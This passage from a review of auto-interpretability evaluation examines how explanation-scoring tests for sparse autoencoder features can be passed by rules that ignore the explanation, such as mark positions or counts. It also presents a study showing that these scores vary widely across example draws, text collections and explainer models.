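The marks behind the 0.979 are a reconstruction, because Neuronpedia didn't store them. Chen rebuilt them from the software's current code and had to infer which version had produced the tests. In the rebuilt tests, the software almost never marks the ninth token of an inactive text. If it had placed those marks at random instead, the result would be much less striking. An inactive text has 3.6 marks on average, so its ninth token would have a mark about 3.6/17, or 21%, of the time. The rule would then be right on only about 79% of inactive texts. If it was still right on about 97% of active ones, its balanced accuracy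 would be

(0.97 + 0.79)/2 = 0.88,

which agrees with Chen's own figure of 0.880. Under this assumption, the rule beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, and the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.16).

Another of Chen's rules avoids this problem because it uses only the number of marks, not their positions. Active texts have 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones 3.6, so the number often shows whether a text is active. This rule scored 0.969 on the same tests, though it still depends on how the software decides how many tokens to mark. This is decent evidence that someone could pass these tests without an explanation, even if the 0.979 turns out to be too high.

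This doesn't mean that the language models did so. Chen looked for texts where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer and found only 16 for each of three language models, 11 active texts without a mark on the ninth token and five inactive texts with one. The language models accepted nine or ten of the 11 active texts and rejected all five inactive ones, so they show little sign of using the position of the marks, although 16 texts are a very small sample. It is unclear whether they used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where a rule based on that number worked well, but such features may be easier anyway.

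Chen also tested whether the problem changes which features look best. A commercial language model called Jev scored 49 features by simulation, both on Neuronpedia's texts and on ordinary texts in which the most active token could be anywhere. The average correlation fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the ordinary texts, but the features kept roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The ordinary texts were also longer, so the position of the most active token may not be the only cause of the drop. Chen concludes that the test doesn't show any harm to the rankings, but says it might have missed a partial reordering.

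The test on ordinary texts also produced good evidence that the scores depend on the explanations. When Chen shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched their features, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and the score of an open model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Chen proposes that researchers report this comparison, together with the best result from any rule that ignores the explanation.

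The original simulation test has a similar weakness. OpenAI's published data lists each neuron's five strongest texts before the random ones. For 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five texts had an average correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the texts in this order, so it can't have used this rule. But the comparison shows how high a scorer can score by knowing which texts activate a neuron without knowing which words do. Chen came up with the rule after seeing the data, so its exact lead over GPT-4 is less trustworthy.

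Intruder tests can contain clues of this kind too. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies features of a model that predicts protein structures, found that the placement of the marks added about 0.03 to a language model's accuracy of 0.343. The effect was fairly small, but the researchers could measure it only because they built a version of the test without the clue.

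### Scoring the same feature again

Even after removing such clues, a researcher has to choose which texts to use, which language model writes the explanation and how to word it. Van der Ben and colleagues varied these choices for about 250 features from each of two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*, which measures whether the texts that fit an explanation are also the ones with the highest activations.

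The table gives the intraclass correlation for each change, with Pythia first and Apertus second. Values near 1 mean consistent scores.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
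| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning should make little difference to its score. This holds for simulation and detection, but fuzzing scores change a great deal. The choice of example texts is a serious problem for all four scores. Some features may respond only to certain kinds of text, so their scores can legitimately change with a different collection of texts, but they shouldn't change with a new random draw from the same collection.

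Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the kind of SAE did, for every score and both language models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the kind of SAE for less than 7%. The kind of SAE had its largest share, 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%. If two papers use different texts and report different scores for their SAEs, the difference is more likely to come from the texts than from the SAEs.

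Averages over many features are much steadier than single scores. On Pythia, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, but average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. A fair comparison of two SAEs should therefore use the same texts for both, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their trained and partly random SAEs.

A list of the highest-scoring features is far less stable than an average score. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the top ten features from one random draw of examples with the top ten from another. For simulation, detection and purity, the two lists overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less, and the same was true of the top 20. Two random picks of ten features from 250 share 0.4 features on average, and share none about two thirds of the time. A paper's list of its "ten highest-scoring features" could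 therefore have been almost entirely different with a new draw of examples.

The features on such a list are partly just lucky. Suppose the average detection score is 0.67 and a feature scores 0.95. With an intraclass correlation of 0.18, its expected score on a new draw is

0.67 + 0.18 × (0.95 − 0.67) = 0.72,

which is barely above average. Choosing features by score may look more objective than choosing them by eye, but with scores this noisy, it mostly selects for luck.

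Reading the explanations wouldn't reveal the problem, because they stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot. Averaging over several draws would help. By a standard formula, it takes about 14 draws to raise an intraclass correlation from 0.18 to 0.75, which counts as good. Detection on Apertus would need about 40 to reach the same level. Where the correlation is zero or negative, as for simulation and purity, the study found no stable differences between features that averaging could reveal.

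Noise also limits how well a score can agree with people, because a score's correlation with any other measurement normally can't exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.18, the limit is about 0.42, even if people's judgements contain no error. Paulo and Belrose found a higher correlation for detection, 0.50, so their version of the score must have been more reliable or their features more varied. Results from one version of a score don't carry over to another with the same name.

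Van der Ben and colleagues tested only reliability, so their study can't show whether the scores would match human judgement if researchers averaged out the noise. Chen's rule about the number of marks always gives the same answers on the same test, whoever applies it, but it doesn't indicate whether the explanation is right.
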